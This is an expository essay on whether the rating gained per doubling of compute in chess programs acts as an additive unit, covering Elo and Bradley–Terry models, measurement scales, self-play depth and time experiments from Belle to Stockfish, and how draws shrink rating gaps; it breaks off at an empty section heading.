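# Whether capability gained per doubling of compute can serve as an additive unit

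## Ratings, doublings and quantities that add

An old rule of thumb in computer chess is that a program gains a fixed number of rating points each time its computer doubles in speed. Monty Newborn, who studied chess programs from the 1970s on, put the gain at about 100 points for "brute force" programs, which examine every line of play to a set depth. If each further ply (one move by one side) multiplies the work by about 5.5, or roughly two and a half doublings, then 100 points per doubling comes to about 250 points per ply. Later versions of the rule give smaller gains. Osterlund, in *Elo versus speed*, a post on a chess programmers' forum, cited a gain of 50 to 70 points and believed the figure came from a 1991 book by Newborn and David Levy.

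Researchers have since reported similar patterns for programs that play Go and Hex, and for language models that spend more computation on each answer. Over at least part of the range, the score rises by roughly equal steps as computing power grows by equal factors, so the results form a roughly straight line when plotted against log compute, the logarithm of the amount of computation. The gain per doubling is the rise in a capability score when computing power doubles and everything else stays fixed.

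A straight-line relationship between rating and doublings of compute suggests that a doubling could serve as a unit. Units of length can be added, so a carpenter who knows the lengths of two boards knows how long they will be end to end without measuring again. If doublings added in the same way, three from a faster chip and two from a longer time limit would equal five, for any program at any starting level. Chess programmers already make this kind of calculation. Code that runs 20% faster provides 0.26 of a doubling, so at 50 rating points per doubling they expect a gain of about 13 points.

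Builders of chess machines needed the rule for forecasting. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* counts only a few hundred notable games between humans and computers under tournament conditions in forty years, too few to determine any one machine's rating. Designers therefore ran self-play matches between two copies of a program that differed only in depth, speed or time, and converted the scores into rating differences. Ken Thompson's matches with his machine Belle showed a gain of about 200 points per ply, though a follow-up found smaller gains at greater depths. In 1990, the Deep Thought team projected that a search of 14 or 15 plies, with some lines followed much further, would reach a rating of 3400. Its successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion in 1997 while playing well below that level.

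The rule also appears in arguments about how fast AI could improve itself. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, considers the view that exponentially growing investment buys only linear gains in performance, so that a machine working on its own improvement would soon slow down. The first possibly relevant fact he lists is that exponentially more computing power gives an unchanged chess program linearly more search depth, which seems to bring linear increases in rating. But he also notes that humans, with roughly four times the cortex of chimpanzees, seem to get more than four times the real-world return from their intelligence, and he concludes that no single law of returns covers all such cases.

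Ed Felten, a computer scientist writing for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, relied more heavily on chess. His graph of computer chess ratings ran nearly straight for more than thirty years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially. If designing machines is like chess in this respect, and intelligence therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, its growth would be barely faster than linear and there would be no explosion. This argument depends on rating points being the right thing to count, which can't be judged without knowing what a rating point is.

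### Elo ratings

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them. The physicist Arpad Elo began work on the system in 1959 for the US Chess Federation, and the World Chess Federation adopted it in 1970. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. A player's expected score is the average number of points per game over a long series. If player A's rating exceeds player B's by D points, A's expected score is

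E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

When D = 0, the expected score E is one half. When D = 400, the odds, E/(1 − E), are exactly ten to one. The 400 is a convention that fits the US federation's older custom of sorting its members into classes 200 points wide.

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player | Odds | Expected score on Elo's original curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.571 | 1.33 | 0.570 |
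| 100 | 0.640 | 1.78 | 0.638 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 3.16 | 0.760 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 10 | 0.923 |

The last column comes from Elo's *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978). Elo at first assumed that each player's performances follow a bell curve around an average, but both federations later programmed the formula above instead. The two curves agree closely up to a rating difference of 200 points and then diverge. Elo worked out that choosing between them by experiment would take very long matches among four players, each rated 200 points below the last. For the first player against the fourth, the bell curve predicts a score of 0.983 and the formula predicts 0.969. Chance variation would hide that difference over a hundred games. A thousand games might reveal it, but Elo did not have enough reliable games between such unequal players.

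An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it differs from the probability of winning. A score of 0.6 can mean 60 wins and 40 losses in a hundred games, or 20 wins and 80 draws. The difference matters for strong programs because they often draw. Berg (2020), in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, found that engines of about equal rating, all above 2900, drew between 46% and 84% of their games, with more draws at higher ratings.

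Inverting the rating formula converts a match score into a rating difference. If a program scores a fraction S of the points against its slower copy, the difference is 400 × log10(S / (1 − S)), so a score of 64% means a difference of about 100 points. If one program wins every game, the formula gives no finite difference, so experimenters need opponents close enough in strength for the weaker one to score some points.

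The Elo formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 1000 points to every rating would leave every prediction the same. Arpad Elo kept 2000 as the mark of a strong club player because chess players were used to it.

Rating differences do add, however. If A is rated 200 points above B, and B 200 above C, then A is 400 above C and should score 0.909 against C. This predicts the results of games not yet played, and it could be wrong. Where it holds, one can divide the scale into equal steps. University at Buffalo's *Analyzing Cognitive Tendencies From Chess Data* (2024), a set of course notes by Regan, does this with "class units" of 200 points, with eleven units from an adult beginner to the world champion and about four more to the best computers.

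The prediction holds approximately. Berg checked the formula against some two million games between people rated at least 2000 and nearly 100,000 games between engines. White, who moves first, scored higher than predicted, by the equivalent of 35 rating points among humans and 39 among engines. This bias cancels when opponents swap colours, but another remains. In lopsided pairings, weaker humans scored somewhat more than predicted, while weaker engines scored less. The results of games between engines rated 200 points apart can therefore imply a larger gap, so ratings that experimenters build from chains of self-play matches call for some caution.

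### From rating points to powers of compute

The same predictions have another form. In the model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, each player has a positive number, the Bradley–Terry strength, here written γ (gamma). A's expected score against B is A's share of the total:

E = γA / (γA + γB)

A player with twice the opponent's strength scores two thirds, and one with ten times the strength scores ten elevenths, or 0.909. That is the score for a 400-point difference in the table, and the agreement is no accident. Dividing top and bottom by γA gives E = 1 / (1 + γB/γA), which matches Elo's formula exactly when γA/γB = 10^(D/400). Taking logarithms,

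rating = 400 × log10(γ) + constant

The constant can be chosen freely because multiplying every player's strength by the same number changes no expected score. Adding rating differences along a chain of players is equivalent to multiplying the odds. If A has odds of 3.16 to 1 against B, and B has the same odds against C, then A has odds of 10 to 1 against C.

Chess ratings look very different when converted to a strength scale. Elo tabulated a novice at 1000, an expert at 2000 and a world champion at 2700, then gave the same three players' strengths as direct ratios of 1, about 316 and about 17,780.

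Suppose now that a program gains a constant g rating points per doubling. Raising its compute from C0 to C takes log2(C/C0) doublings, so its rating rises by g × log2(C/C0). To turn this into strength, note that doubling a player's strength adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120.4, points to the rating. Each doubling of compute therefore brings g/120.4 doublings of strength, and

γ is proportional to C^(g/120.4)

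A constant rating gain per doubling of compute is equivalent to strength growing as a power of compute. If the gain g is 120 rating points, the exponent is 1 and strength is proportional to compute, so a program with twice its opponent's compute has twice the strength and scores two thirds of the points in play. If g is 60, the exponent is 0.5 and strength grows as the square root of compute. Doubling strength then takes four times the compute, and a program with twice its opponent's compute scores only about 58.5% of the points. Newborn's gain of 100 rating points corresponds to an exponent of 0.83, and the later range of 50 to 70 corresponds to exponents between 0.42 and 0.58.

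In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) state the equivalence for tenfold steps, with c points per tenfold increase giving an exponent of c/400. They add that power laws in game-playing programs sometimes went unnoticed because researchers plotted Elo ratings, and a power law looks like a straight line when Elo is plotted against log compute.

No such line can go on forever in a game like chess, because no player can be stronger than one who plays perfectly, never making a move that worsens the result the position allows. In a follow-up post, Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), Felten used the Elo formula to show how near that ceiling may be. A player who errs on one move in a hundred, in games of fifty moves a side, gets through about half of all games without a mistake and does as well in those as a perfect opponent. The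 player therefore scores at least a quarter of the available points, which puts the ceiling less than 200 Elo points above them. Felten cited research by Regan that placed perfect play around 3600. Regan's 2024 notes already put engines above 3600, which casts doubt on that figure but not on the existence of a ceiling.

### Hardness, temperature and mass

Felten also responded to the objection that he had picked his scale to suit his argument. He defined ExpElo as the exponential of the Elo rating, which is essentially Bradley–Terry strength. ExpElo predicts the same results as Elo, but chess progress that is linear in Elo becomes exponential in ExpElo. He preferred Elo as the more natural measure because chess federations had long divided players into classes of equal width in rating points. A reader, Sami Liedes, replied that players can only really be ordered from worse to better, and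 that any numbers attached to that order are arbitrary. Felten granted that this was arguably correct for chess.

The dispute is about what kind of scale a rating is. Mineralogists rank minerals by which scratches which, and on the usual scale topaz has hardness 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10. These numbers show only the order. Other tests show a much larger gap in hardness between corundum and diamond than between topaz and corundum. Replacing the numbers with 80, 81 and 500 would not change the result of any scratch test. A replacement that keeps the order of all items but may stretch or shrink the gaps is called a monotone rescaling. If Liedes is right, Elo and ExpElo are two of endlessly many monotone rescalings of one ranking, and "equal gains per doubling" is a product of the scale chosen.

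On an interval scale, differences can be compared but the zero is arbitrary. Celsius is an example. The step from 10° to 20° is as large as the step from 20° to 30°, and the two steps are also equal in Fahrenheit. But 20° is not twice as hot as 10°, because the zero is a convention. In Fahrenheit the same temperatures are 68° and 50°, and 68 is not twice 50. Elo classed his own rating system as an interval scale.

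Mass is an extensive quantity, meaning that its values add when two objects are combined in a stated way. Two 200-gram cups of water weigh 400 grams together. Temperature doesn't add this way, since mixing two cups of water at 20° gives water at 20°, not 40°. The combining operation is called concatenation, and for length it means laying rods end to end. It must be possible to perform it on the objects themselves, not just on their numbers. Measurement theorists have set out the exact conditions, and a theorem by Otto Hölder guarantees an additive scale wherever they hold.

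Chess ratings add only in the weaker sense, in that the differences between them add. The gap from A to B plus the gap from B to C equals the gap from A to C, just as successive rises in temperature add up. The ratings themselves don't add when players team up, so two club players rated 1500 who consult over their moves do not play like a 3000-rated engine.

Log compute could be an extensive quantity like mass, an interval scale like Celsius, or a relabelling that happens to make curves look straight. The operations that two computers carry out add together, but it is much less clear what one would have to combine for the logarithms of those operation counts to add. The choice between the other two options depends partly on evidence. We can measure a chess player's strength in doublings by counting how many times we must double a reference program's compute, from a fixed starting point, before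 it plays equally well. If each doubling adds the same number of Elo points, this count differs from the player's Elo rating only in its unit and its zero, as Fahrenheit differs from Celsius. If later doublings add fewer points, the two scales still rank players in the same order, but gaps that are equal on one may be unequal on the other.

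## Chess programs searching one level deeper, 1982 to 2013

The first people to test whether every doubling of compute adds the same number of rating points mostly varied search depth rather than time. A programmer can set depth exactly, and a match between a program searching six plies and a copy searching five should give much the same result on a slow computer as on a fast one. Each extra ply multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, so equal steps in depth are roughly equal steps in log compute.

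### What a ply costs

In a typical position the side to move has 30 to 40 legal moves, so a program that examined every line would do about 35 times as much work for each further ply. Chess programs avoid most of this work with alpha-beta search. Suppose a program has found that its first candidate move leads to an equal position, and then finds that the opponent can answer the second by winning a pawn. It can drop the second candidate without checking whether another reply would be even worse for it. The program still chooses the move that a full search would have chosen. Regan shows that when a program considers good moves early, it needs to examine only about the square root of the full number of lines, which reduces the factor per ply to about 6.

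If the work grows by a factor b with each ply, then a ply is log2(b) doublings, and

gain per doubling = gain per ply / log2(b)

Thompson and Joe Condon, who built Belle at Bell Laboratories, took b to be 5.5. A ply is then 2.46 doublings, so 250 points per ply works out to about 100 per doubling, which is Newborn's figure. If b were 6, the result would be 97, so it doesn't depend much on the exact value of b.

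Later programs search the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply. By Regan's account, this takes the factor by which each extra ply multiplies the computation below 2, so a ply takes less than one doubling. A gain of 60 points per ply would then mean more than 60 points per doubling for such a program, but only about 24 for Belle. In *Computer Chess Strength*, a post on a chess programmers' forum, jack512 asked whether Thompson's 100 points per doubling still held. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the program Crafty, put the gain at about 50 points per ply and said that a ply often takes less than twice the time.

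Gains per ply from different decades therefore cannot be compared directly. Within one program, the pattern across depths is still informative if each extra ply multiplies the compute needed by about the same factor. Even then, the stated depth is only nominal, because most programs search captures and checks beyond it and cut other lines short.

### Belle and the experiments that followed

In his first experiment, published in 1982, Thompson matched versions of Belle that searched one ply apart, at depths from 3 to 8, with 20 games per pair. The four-ply version took 16 of the 20 points from the three-ply version, and the five-ply version took 14.5 from the four-ply. The average gain was 246 rating points per ply. In 1983 Condon and Thompson played every pair of depths from 4 to 9 against each other, again with 20 games per pair, and the average gain was 217. This time the gains seemed to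 shrink a little from about six plies on, and they noted that ratings had not grown as fast as Newborn's rule predicted.

In the Computer History Museum's *Thompson, Ken oral history* (2005), Thompson recalled a gain of 100 points for every doubling in that era. But he thought Belle had been on the steep part of a curve that would flatten later, and that it had been too early to see where.

Other programmers repeated the experiment over the next fifteen years. *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) collects their results. The last column below converts gains per ply to gains per doubling using Belle's factor of 5.5, which is only a guess for the other machines. TechMate and Zugzwang needed no conversion because their programmers varied time or speed directly.

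| Program | Year | What differed | Games per match | Gain per ply | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belle | 1982 | depth, 3 to 8 | 20 | 246 | 100 |
| Belle | 1983 | depth, 4 to 9 | 20 | 217 | 88 |
| TechMate | 1988 | time | 32 to 1,367 | – | 156 |
| Hitech | 1990 | depth, 4 to 9 | 16 | 195 | 79 |
| Lotech | 1990 | depth, 4 to 9 | 16 | 232 | 94 |
| Zugzwang | 1994 | speed | 50 | – | 109 |
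| Phoenix | 1996 | depth, 3 to 9 | 20 | 228 | 93 |
| The Turk | 1997 | depth, 3 to 9 | 80 | 200 | 81 |

Alex and Barbara Szabo got the TechMate figure by linking two Atari ST home computers and having copies of the program play 6,882 games at different time limits. Szabo and Szabo (1988) combined their results with Belle's and concluded that the advantage of better technology "rapidly decreases" as machines improve. Heinz saw a slight decline at long time limits in the same data, but the slowest versions had played too few games to establish it.

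Mysliwietz ran two copies of Zugzwang on a parallel computer, giving one about twice the speed of the other by assigning it more processors. He did this for nine successive doublings, so the fastest version ran about 500 times as fast as the slowest. The gain averaged 109 points per doubling and did not decline. This is the best support among the early experiments for a constant gain per doubling, because it requires no assumption about how much computation an extra ply takes.

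Lotech was a version of Hitech with much of its chess knowledge removed. It evaluated material, piece placement and pawn structure, but did not evaluate king safety, for example. Lotech searching nine plies beat Hitech searching six by only 9.5 points to 6.5, so the missing knowledge was worth nearly three plies. A number of plies or doublings therefore describes playing strength only if the program is specified.

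### Hidden decline or too few games

Nearly everyone expected the gains from deeper search to shrink eventually, and they seemed to in Othello and checkers, but not in chess. Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) argued in *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* that the gains shrank in chess too, but that match scores hid the decline because programs searching up to nine plies made so many errors and played such long games against themselves.

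A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose the deeper copy wins whenever its opponent makes a decisive mistake, and the opponent makes one on 3% of its moves. In a game of 80 moves, the deeper copy then has a 91% chance of winning. If both copies search a ply deeper and the mistake rate falls to 2%, that chance is still 80%. In a game of 20 moves, the same improvement would lower it from 46% to 33%. The stronger side's score therefore stays high in long games with many errors, even as its advantage on each move shrinks. For this reason, Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997) called the published straight lines in chess "misleading" in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*.

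*Self-Play Experiments Revisited* (Heinz, 2000) reanalysed the published matches in chess, checkers and Othello and found that none of them demonstrated diminishing returns with confidence. Heinz therefore thought there was not yet an anomaly in chess to explain. If the deeper version scores 75% over 20 games, a gap of 191 Elo points, its true score could plausibly be anywhere between about 56% and 94%, so the real gap might be as small as 40 points or as large as 480. With 1,000 games, the range narrows to roughly 167 to 217. Heinz estimated that detecting diminishing returns would take 400 games per version and that measuring their size would take at least 1,000.

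In the newsgroup discussion *Suggested chess experiment*, Arsenault (1999) proposed much the same matches that Thompson had played and guessed that 16 games in each might be enough for 95% confidence. Heinz replied that measuring a gap of 70 points takes about 500 games, and a gap of 40 to 50 points about 1,000. Even for the Zugzwang result, he put the true average gain between 76 and 143 points, a range too wide to support a decline or rule one out.

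Some researchers used test positions instead of matches. They had a program search each of several hundred positions one ply deeper at a time and counted how often its chosen move changed. Hyatt and Newborn did this with Crafty in 1997 and found that the move changed in about 15% to 17% of positions at each ply from 9 to 14, with hardly any decline. Heinz's program, DarkThought, still changed its move about 15% of the time at 16 plies. Steenhuisen (2005) took Crafty to 20 plies and found that the chance of a new best move fell exponentially with depth.

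A changed move need not be a better one, though. Guid and Bratko (2007) studied more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games and found that the rate of changed moves depended not only on depth but also on how favourable the position was and how well the program judged positions before searching. Counts of changed moves can suggest that fewer errors remain for deeper search to correct, but they can't be converted into rating points.

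### Fritz 6

Heinz then ran an experiment of the size he had called for, using the commercial program Fritz 6. At his request, its publisher added an option for self-play with a depth handicap. Seven matches between copies searching one ply apart, from 5 to 12 plies, totalled 14,650 games. The copies played each opening twice, with colours reversed. In a separate match of 2,500 games between identical eight-ply copies, White scored 51.4%, so neither the openings nor the colours gave much of an advantage.

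Heinz later published a fuller version with 3,000 games in every match. Its results are in the last column, and the results from 2000 are in the columns before it.

| Depths | Games | Score of deeper copy | Draws | Rating gain | Rating gain, 3,000 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 v 5 | 3,000 | 71.5% | 30.5% | 159 | 159 |
| 7 v 6 | 3,000 | 72.5% | 35.5% | 169 | 169 |
| 8 v 7 | 3,000 | 68.8% | 40.4% | 137 | 137 |
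| 9 v 8 | 2,500 | 66.4% | 45.3% | 118 | 134 |
| 10 v 9 | 1,050 | 65.6% | 48.5% | 112 | 115 |
| 11 v 10 | 1,050 | 64.1% | 51.3% | 101 | 92 |
| 12 v 11 | 1,050 | 61.9% | 52.4% | 84 | 84 |

The gain per ply halved between the second match and the last. Heinz found with 95% confidence that the gains in the four deepest matches were smaller than those in the two shallowest. He could not exclude the possibility that the gain was constant up to eight plies and constant at a lower level beyond that, though he thought it very unlikely. The deeper copy lost roughly 11% of games at every depth, but draws replaced many of its wins as depth increased, so the steepness of the decline depends partly on how one counts draws.

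Haworth, in *Self-Play* (2003), found that Heinz had been too cautious. Heinz treated each game as a win or a loss, counting two draws as one of each. That exaggerates the part played by chance, because a drawn game moves the score less than a decisive one. If s is the expected score and d the share of draws, the variance of a single game's score is

s(1 − s) − d/4

For the match between 12 and 11 plies, the first term is 0.236 and the correction for draws is 0.133, which leaves less than half the variance Heinz had assumed. Haworth also treated the matches as independent, so the error in the difference between two scores is smaller than the sum of their separate errors.

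By this calculation, the deeper copy's score almost certainly falls between nearly every pair of matches, except consecutive matches with almost equal scores. Haworth had only 68% confidence that it fell between the 8 v 7 and 9 v 8 matches, and about 90% that it fell between the last two. He also wondered whether odd and even depths should be compared separately, in case the program's evaluation of a position favours whichever side is to move. The score still falls when the depths are separated this way, with more than 99.9% confidence in each series.

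At shallow depths, the gain rose from 159 points to 169. Haworth's figures make a real rise more likely than not, but don't establish it. He suggested that extra depth might help more once a chess program plays well enough that its moves are not nearly random. Althoefer (2010), in *Game Self-Play with Pure Monte-Carlo*, later reported a similar effect in programs that choose moves by playing out random games, where the stronger side's score could be closer to 50% when resources were very small.

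These gains are per ply, and Heinz's tables contain no search times or position counts from which to work out how much work each ply added. If each ply multiplied the work by the same factor, whatever its size, the gain per doubling also halved. The gain per doubling would have stayed level only if that factor had dropped sharply with depth. For example, if the seventh ply had multiplied the work by 4 and the twelfth by only 2, the gain would have been about 84 points per doubling at both depths. Such a large drop within one program is unlikely, since Regan describes the work as growing in a nearly geometric series from one depth to the next. The fall in Fritz's gain per ply is therefore good evidence that its gain per doubling also fell, though it doesn't show exactly how much.

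### Do the steps add up?

In the fuller version, Fritz's seven steps add up to a lead of 890 points for the 12-ply copy over the 5-ply copy. The Elo formula predicts that a player with that lead would score 99.4% in a direct match, but Heinz matched only copies at neighbouring depths. Checking the sum requires an experiment in which copies at distant depths also play each other.

The Hitech team played every version against every other, and Hyatt posted their full table of scores in the discussion that Arsenault had started. Converting those scores to rating differences allows four comparisons across gaps of two plies. The two one-ply steps from 4 to 6 plies add up to 484 points, while the direct match gives 394. The corresponding figures are 382 and 394 from 5 to 7 plies, 446 and 470 from 6 to 8, and 509 and 470 from 7 to 9. The sum is higher than the direct figure twice and lower twice.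 This is a very coarse check because each match had only 16 games, and changing one draw to a win can move the direct figure by more than 70 points.

In 2013 Diogo Ferreira published a much larger experiment of this kind with the engine Houdini 1.5a, in which each pair of versions played 200 games. The gain was about 140 to 157 points per ply at depths 6 to 9 and only 62 to 66 at depths 19 and 20. Ferreira therefore found the decline in gains per ply in a stronger program and at depths well beyond those Heinz had reached.

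His table of scores also makes it possible to compare chains of single steps with direct matches at both ends of the range.

| Depths | Sum of four single steps | Direct match | Score predicted from the sum | Score in the direct match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 10 | 667 | 676 | 97.9% | 98.0% |
| 16 to 20 | 196 | 301 | 75.6% | 85.0% |

At the shallow end, the 10-ply version took 196 of the 200 points from the 6-ply version, which implies a rating gap of 676 Elo. The sum of the steps between them is within nine Elo of that figure, but such close agreement is partly luck. One match point fewer would have implied a gap of 636, and one more would have implied 727, so the match could not have detected a moderate difference between the sum of the steps and the true gap.

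At the greatest search depths, the direct match gives 105 points more than the sum of the four single steps. Those steps average 49 points each, or a score of about 57%. With 200 games per step, each figure has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 25 points if there are no draws, so the sum of four independent steps has a standard error of 50. The direct match has a standard error of 34, and combining the two (by the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about 60. The discrepancy is 1.7 times that, and chance would produce one at least as large about one time in twelve.

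Draws make chance a less likely explanation, for the reason Haworth gave. If half the games between neighbouring depths were drawn, and a quarter of those between 16 and 20 plies, the combined standard error would fall to about 43 points. The discrepancy would be about 2.5 standard errors, and chance would produce one that large about once in 75 trials.

The discrepancy is also in the same direction as the one Berg found among engines in general, where the weaker side in a lopsided pairing scores less than the formula predicts. So there is some reason to think that Elo steps no longer add exactly when search depths are high, and that summing the gaps from narrow matches understates the full Elo difference. A few thousand more games between the 16-ply and 20-ply versions, and between adjacent versions in that range, would settle the question for Houdini.

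Houdini's average gain per ply declined by both measures. Measured by single steps, it fell from 167 points between depths 6 and 10 to 49 points between depths 16 and 20. Measured by direct matches, it fell from 169 points to 75 over the same depths.

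## Chess engines given twice the time, and the effect of draws

Later experimenters gave one copy of an engine twice as much time as the other, or let it examine twice as many positions per move, so they did not need to work out how much compute a ply takes. By the 2010s an ordinary desktop computer could play thousands of such games.

### From one doubling to the next

In *Scaling at 2x nodes (or doubling time control)*, Kai Laskos (2013) tested copies of Houdini 3, one of the strongest engines of the time, limiting each copy to a fixed number of positions (nodes) per move. The copy with 4,000 nodes per move finished 303 points ahead of the copy with 2,000. Doubling from 2 million to 4 million nodes gained only 79 points.

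In *Doubling of time control* (2016), Andreas Strangmüller, posting as fastgm, doubled the clock time of Komodo 9.3 eight times. The shortest games allowed each side 10 seconds plus 0.1 seconds per move, and the longest about 43 minutes plus 25.6 seconds per move. Each match had 3,000 games, with each copy of the engine playing both sides of 1,500 openings, and all games ran to their natural end. In October 2021 the chess site rebel13.nl tested eleven engines, three of which appear below, at average times of 1 to 16 seconds per move. The Komodo 5 results come from a separate test by Laskos.

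| Engine | What doubled | Elo gain at each successive doubling | Exponent, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houdini 3 | nodes per move, from 2,000 | 303, 280, 237, 208, 179, 156, 136, 134, 115, 93, 79 | 2.52, 0.66 |
| Komodo 5 | time per move, from 0.5 s | 107, 93, 81 | 0.89, 0.67 |
| Komodo 9.3 | clock time, from 10 s | 144, 133, 112, 101, 93, 73, 59, 51 | 1.20, 0.42 |
| Stockfish 14 | time per move, from 1 s | 37, 35, 15, 27 | 0.31, 0.22 |
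| Stockfish 11 | time per move, from 1 s | 88, 81, 74, 54 | 0.73, 0.45 |
| Fruit 2.1 | time per move, from 1 s | 121, 114, 124, 112 | 1.00, 0.93 |

The last column shows each gain divided by 120.4, which is the power of compute to which strength is locally proportional. The first doubling of compute multiplied Houdini's Bradley–Terry strength by 5.7, while the last multiplied it by only 1.6. No single exponent fits Houdini or Komodo 9.3 over the whole range.

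Fruit, an engine about 1,000 points weaker than Stockfish 14, comes much closer to a constant gain per doubling, with strength roughly proportional to compute. But the rebel13.nl test included only about 1,750 Fruit games across all four doublings, so each figure could be off by up to about 35 points and a moderate decline could go unnoticed. The difference between engines is clearer. Going from 8 to 16 seconds per move was worth 112 points to Fruit and about 25 to Stockfish 14, so three doublings do not have the same value for every program.

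In fastgm's experiment, Komodo 9.3's average search depth rose from 15.4 to 29.9 plies, with every doubling of time adding between 1.65 and 1.95 plies. Depth grew almost linearly with log compute while the rating gain per doubling fell by nearly two thirds, so the decline did not come from extra time adding less depth.

Stockfish's developers measure the value of much smaller changes in speed. A copy of their test data, *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games at fishtest* (2023), gives 2.10 Elo points for each 1% of extra speed in games with 10 seconds per side, and 1.43 points in games with 60 seconds. A 1% speedup is 0.0144 of a doubling, so the slopes are about 146 and 100 points per doubling. The estimate holds only for speedups below about 5%, so it doesn't measure the gain from a full doubling. The slope of 100 points in the 60-second games, played at a little over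 a second per move, is nearly three times what rebel13.nl found for Stockfish 14 at a similar pace. Variations in version, hardware and openings could each explain part of the difference.

### How far the curves extend

If the gain per doubling shrinks by a steady proportion, the total gain has a limit, even with unlimited time. Laskos, in *Elo points gain from doubling time*, worked out such a limit for Komodo 5, which he had matched at four speeds against Houdini 3 at one second per move. His fitted rule was

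gain per doubling = 107 × t^(−0.20)

where t is the longer of the two times, in seconds per move. Doubling t multiplies the gain by 2^(−0.20), or 0.87, so each doubling brings 87% of the gain before it. At three minutes per move, a normal tournament pace, the rule gives about 38 points. The gains from all further doublings add up to

107 + 93 + 81 + … = 107 / (1 − 0.87) ≈ 820

Laskos counted these 820 points from one second per move, but the sum should start at half a second because the 107-point step is from half a second to one second. He put the resulting ceiling at roughly 4000 on the rating lists of the time.

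H. G. Muller, a chess programmer, replied that the results supported a rule of thumb of 100 points per doubling and that the rest was mostly an analysis of noise. By his figures, the gain from half a second to one second was 7 points above 100, with an error of 4.2, and the gain from two seconds to four was 19 points below, with an error of 6.3. The second difference is three times its error, so the decline is probably real, but the estimated ceiling depends heavily on the rule used to extrapolate. *Elo points gain from doubling time* gives another rule, based on several versions of Komodo, which gained about 90 points from a doubling at 1.5 seconds per move and 70 at 15 seconds. Under this rule, a doubling at t seconds per move adds 100 × t^(−0.15) points. The two rules give similar gains over the measured range, but this one implies a total of about 1,000 further points from unlimited doublings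 starting at one second per move.

For Houdini 3, Laskos fitted a curve for the gain per doubling that falls more slowly at long times. Summing the gains over endless doublings gives an engine with unlimited time a rating of 4870, which is 1,700 points above Houdini's normal rating. Any sound engine should play perfectly with unlimited time, so 4000 and 4870 are both estimates of the rating of perfect play. The evidence that gains decline is much stronger than the evidence about the rating at which they stop.

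In 2020 Laskos withdrew his general claims about gains per doubling and the rating of a perfect engine. He wrote in *Doubling of time control* that both depend on the openings, the opponents and the way a rating model treats draws. A perfect player that did not try to set problems for weaker opponents could draw many games against them and be rated below some imperfect engines. One that was good at luring opponents into mistakes might have no upper limit to its rating.

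Forum users still disagree about how close the top engines are to that limit. In *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, a discussion from March 2026, one contributor argued that if an engine gained nothing from doubling its speed, it would lose nothing from halving its thinking time, and one could keep halving it. That argument works only if every doubling brings the same gain. An engine that gains nothing from its next doubling may still have gained a great deal from earlier ones, and the contributor went on to acknowledge this for engines that already play nearly perfectly.

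### How draws shrink an Elo gap

When Strangmüller published his results, Dann Corbit objected in *Doubling of time control* that they exposed a fundamental flaw in the Elo model. He argued that an engine with an hour to think will find much better moves than one with a second, and that the rating differences probably shrank because both sides played more carefully and therefore drew more often. Sven Schüle pointed out that the ratings still rose, by 766 points in all, and that only the differences shrank. Both points are correct, and the arithmetic of a match score shows how much draws can reduce a rating difference.

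Let d be the share of games that end in a draw, and let r be the number of games the stronger side wins for each one it loses. If S is its score, then

2S − 1 = (1 − d) × (r − 1) / (r + 1)

The stronger side's lead in points per game equals the share of decisive games multiplied by its average lead in those games. If the faster copy wins four games for each one it loses, whatever the share of draws, its lead in decisive games stays at 0.6 points per game. With 20% draws, it scores 74%, a gap of 182 Elo points. With 50% draws, its score falls to 65% and the gap to 108 points. With 80% draws, the score is 56% and the gap is 42 points.

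A win/loss rating leaves out draws. The rating difference is 400 × log10(r), where r is the ratio of wins to losses, and in this example it stays at 241 points throughout. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Muller described a more extreme case, with 90% draws, 9.9% wins and 0.1% losses. The Elo gap is then about 34 points, though one side wins 99 times as often as it loses. He concluded that a small Elo difference is very misleading when nearly all games are drawn.

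The Stockfish project's documentation describes draw rates approaching 100% between top engines of similar strength when they start from balanced openings, especially in longer games on powerful hardware. In its example match, one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. This convincing victory amounts to only about 60 Elo points, compared with 391 under a rating based only on wins and losses. In rebel13.nl's matches between copies of Stockfish 14, 83% to 89% of the games at each doubling were draws.

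Different engines also draw against each other more often when they have more time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics*, draws on one rating list rose from 31% of games at four minutes for 40 moves to 41% at two hours.

Adam Hair collected the clearest evidence on how this affects doublings, using the engine Gaviota. He posted it in *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?* and argued that the apparent fall in gains was largely an artefact of draws. He fixed the number of nodes instead of the time because he found that more reliable for generating many games. The last column below is calculated from his two ratings using the formula above.

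| Nodes per move | Gain with draws | Gain without draws | Implied share of draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 v 2,000 | 194 | 265 | 21% |
| 8,000 v 4,000 | 178 | 260 | 25% |
| 16,000 v 8,000 | 165 | 263 | 31% |
| 32,000 v 16,000 | 152 | 253 | 34% |
| 64,000 v 32,000 | 146 | 254 | 36% |
| 128,000 v 64,000 | 126 | 234 | 41% |
| 256,000 v 128,000 | 124 | 245 | 44% |

The gain fell by 36% with draws counted but by only 8% without them. Hair also tested many node counts between these, which help show whether the smaller fall is real. The win/loss gain averages 264 points over his five smallest node counts and 240 over his five largest, so some decline probably remains, though it is far smaller than the decline in Elo.

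Hair added that the difference in strength between two engines affects the draw rate much less than their average strength does. Draws can therefore distort a whole series of self-play matches, because the handicap stays the same at each step but both copies get stronger, so each match has more draws than the one before.

### Ratings from wins and losses only

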